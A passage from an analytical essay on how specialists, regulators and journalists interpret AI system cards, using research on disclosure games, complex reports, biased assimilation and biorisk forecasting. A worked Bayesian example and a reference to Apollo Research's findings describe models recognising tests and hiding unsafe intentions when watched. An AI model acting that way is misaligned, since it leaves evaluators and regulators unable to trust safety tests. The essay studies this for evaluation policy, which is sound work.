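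Counting how many teams reach statistical significance can overstate their disagreement, because a team that just misses significance may have almost the same estimate as a team that just reaches it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, even when their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar. When the researchers combined results across the teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

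At least some of the disagreement therefore arose late, when each team had to reduce a detailed map to a yes or no. Similarly, if a developer publishes only whether a model is below a threshold, readers may argue about that verdict without discovering that they would nearly agree about the underlying estimate.

Combining analyses can't remove an error they all share. For example, every outside re-fit of METR's data used METR's task lengths, so an error in those lengths could affect all of them. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also recommend sharing the full workflow and reporting several analyses of the same data, which would at least show readers how much a result depends on the analyst's choices.

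Researchers in the field also bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and they overestimated how likely significant findings were. Even those who knew the dataset firsthand did so. A developer's staff could similarly know their own test very well and still misjudge what other experts will conclude from it.

Both studies apply quite well to specialists who re-analyse individual test runs, since the participants were researchers doing their usual work. They apply less well to readers of a system card, because the developer has already chosen one analysis and reported its result. These readers may agree with each other more than the 29 teams did, but only because they can't see the results that other reasonable analyses would have produced.

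### Whether readers are suspicious of silence

According to one economic theory, readers shouldn't need a law to make companies disclose bad results. A company with a good result will publish it, so readers should assume that a company that publishes nothing has a bad one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose a safety test can give a score of 90, 60 or 30, where higher is safer and each score is equally likely. The developer can publish the true score or nothing, and it wants readers to think the score is as high as possible.

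1. If readers learned nothing from silence, they would guess 60, the average of all three scores. A developer with a 90 would do better by publishing.
2. Once readers expect this, they know that a silent developer has a 60 or a 30. They guess 45, so a developer with a 60 publishes too.
3. Only a developer with a 30 still has no reason to publish, so readers who see no score should guess 30.

The argument rests on three assumptions: readers know the developer has a result, the developer can't lie about it, and publishing does no harm. The last often fails for AI evaluations because some details could help an attacker. Suppose that security concerns prevent publication in one case out of five, whatever the score. Developers who score 90 or 60 then withhold their results a fifth of the time, and those who score 30 always do. Readers can't tell which developers have a good reason for withholding.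 The average withheld score is about 43, so even perfectly rational readers will overestimate a developer that is hiding a 30.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game without this complication. A sender had private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver had to work out what the sender knew. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for all senders except those with middling information. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

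The senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. In the example with three scores, suppose half the readers still guess 60 when they see no score and half correctly guess 30. The average guess is then 45, which is 15 points higher than if a developer with a 30 had published its score.

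With feedback after every round, players gradually learned to distrust silence, and senders moved towards full disclosure. A regulator gets much less feedback and may not find out for months, if ever, what a developer left out of a system card.

Specialists who read many cards are probably more suspicious than the receivers in the game, because they know which tests are standard and can notice when one disappears. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* suggests why this might help. Receivers may find it easier to think about what hidden attributes mean when they can see that the sender has revealed others. A checklist such as STREAM could help less experienced readers in the same way by listing each missing item beside the ones the developer supplied.

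### Reports that are more complicated than they need to be

It is much harder for a disclosure law to forbid confusing reports than to forbid silence. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a second experiment in which senders had to report the truth but could make the report hard to read.

Each sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender could report it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. A sender with an 8 could report "8" or "5, −3, 10, −4". The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. The 294 participants in the main sessions, none older than 25, played 30 rounds each and switched between the two roles.

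Senders' reports contained more than five numbers in over half of the rounds, and at least 15 in most of those. As the game went on, senders increasingly gave simple reports when the true number was from 8 to 10 and very complicated ones when it was from 1 to 3. This worked because receivers guessed too high when a report was complicated and the true number was low or middling. Everyone learned the true number after each round, but this feedback didn't correct the mistake, although it had stopped people from trusting silence.

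The receivers' guesses could mean that they didn't realise senders were using complexity to hide low numbers, or that they realised it but trusted their own arithmetic too much. An overconfident receiver who adds up a long string and gets 6 will guess 6, but should guess lower, because the sum could be wrong and senders usually use long strings for low numbers.

Jin and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs afterwards, and the answers suggested overconfidence. But they didn't pay for accurate answers to those questions, so the other explanation remains possible.

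The experiment doesn't show that AI developers write long system cards to confuse people. A 319-page card contains many results that can't fit in one number, and leaving them out would make outsiders worse off. Specialists also have far more than a minute to read it and can get help from colleagues or an AI model. A journalist writing on launch day is closer to the receivers' position. For specialists, the bigger worry is overconfidence, because after working through hundreds of pages they could easily forget that they may have misunderstood some of them.

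Some experts may also choose not to read a difficult disclosure. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players benefit from matching each other's choices, much as investors benefit from predicting what other investors will do. Players who could understand an extra disclosure became less likely to analyse it, especially when they thought the others wouldn't understand it. Investors in AI companies could plausibly behave the same way. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe has no similar reason to match other people's choices, though an adviser who expects politicians to follow the headlines might put less effort into the details.

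### Mixed evidence and prior beliefs

Many system cards contain both reassuring and alarming results, and readers could accept only the ones that fit their existing opinions. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the classic experiment on this. The researchers showed 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterward reported holding their original opinions more strongly.

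The experiment supports the claims that people judge evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion, and that mixed evidence therefore makes their opinions diverge further. The first claim has held up better than the second.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies on two controversial issues and again found substantial bias in how people judged the evidence. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but this was in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Such reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of attitudes before and after, because someone who has just defended an opinion may feel that it has strengthened when it has not.

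*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes people who move from a moderate opinion to an extreme one from people who start neutral and form a moderate opinion. It counts only the first change as genuine polarisation, and finds that it happens but isn't common. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments to look for a related effect, where people respond to unwelcome information by holding their original view more strongly, and found no evidence of it.

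These later studies make it less likely that publishing mixed results will generally push readers apart. But Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that readers who do move apart may still have evaluated the evidence without bias. This can happen, for example, when they disagree about a background question that determines what the evidence means.

With AI, the background question might be whether a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose two readers interpret a safety test in which a model behaved perfectly throughout.

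| | Reader who thinks the model can't recognise tests | Reader who thinks it can |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that the model is safe | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of perfect behaviour if it is safe | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of perfect behaviour if it is unsafe | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Belief that the model is safe after the test | 75% | 32% |

The first reader thinks an unsafe model would probably have slipped up, so they find perfect behaviour reassuring. The second reader expects an unsafe model to hide its intentions whenever it detects a test and an honest model to make an occasional innocent mistake, so perfect behaviour makes them slightly suspicious. Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly, and the gap between their estimates grows from 20 percentage points to 43.

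More tests of the same kind would make these two readers disagree even more. They would benefit more from evidence on the question that divides them, such as Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.5 often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

It's unclear how much the research on capital punishment applies to specialists. Most people's opinions about capital punishment are moral as well as factual, and specialists' opinions about a newly released model are probably weaker. A developer that has publicly called its model safe, or an official who has publicly called it dangerous, has more at stake and may react more like the 1979 undergraduates. Experts are also better at finding flaws in a study, which could make them judge it more fairly or just help them dismiss results they dislike.

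### Forecasters who learned the result of a trial

The closest evidence from AI comes from people who forecast biological risks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models didn't measurably help novices, which let researchers see how experts react to a surprising result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before they knew the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Each predicted how many novices would complete the trial's three main tasks.

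| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions, though there were so few of them that chance could explain the gap. A regulator choosing which outsiders to believe should be careful about assuming that subject experts are the best at predicting how much a model will help a novice.

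Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and again estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The 30 who kept their estimates may have had good reason, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from accidents or from skilled scientists has little reason to change their estimate based on how novices did. Among those who did change their estimates, nearly three times as many lowered them as raised them, so the result didn't polarize the group the way mixed evidence had in 1979.

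The forecasters' estimates also ended up much closer together. But the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's result, and either could have caused this. Parry and colleagues could have separated the two effects by showing some forecasters only the result. The agreement also doesn't show that the forecasts improved, and nobody will know whether they did until after 2028.

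Forecasters treated the trial as relevant to the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a repeat with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, the kind of result that appears in system cards. Most participants didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

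If experts reacted to real scores as they said they would react to imaginary ones, later forecasts should have been close to 1.5%, but the forecasters in the trial study, which began after August 2025, started with a median of 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about o3's score. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that people can predict how much a test result will change their minds. It also complicates the proposal that developers should publish beforehand which results would worry them, because developers may find those results less worrying when they actually get them.

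The experts' estimates also depended heavily on safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A specialist who reads only the capability results in a system card could therefore interpret them correctly and still be wrong about the overall risk by a factor of three.

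The participants in these two surveys resemble the specialists who read system cards much more than students playing a number game do. But they saw either a clear result from an independent trial or an imaginary score, not an ambiguous safety result in a real system card with the developer's interpretation beside it.

Researchers could test whether disclosure helps readers by using an old model whose abilities later became clear. Meta's hacking tests would be a good choice, because other researchers eventually raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Researchers could randomly give specialists who didn't know this Meta's verdict, its score, the test details or the transcripts, and ask them to estimate how well the model would do with better elicitation. If those with the transcripts came closer to 100% than those with only the score, disclosing the transcripts would have helped. The experiment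 would also need models whose low scores turned out to be accurate, or readers could do well just by distrusting every reassuring result.
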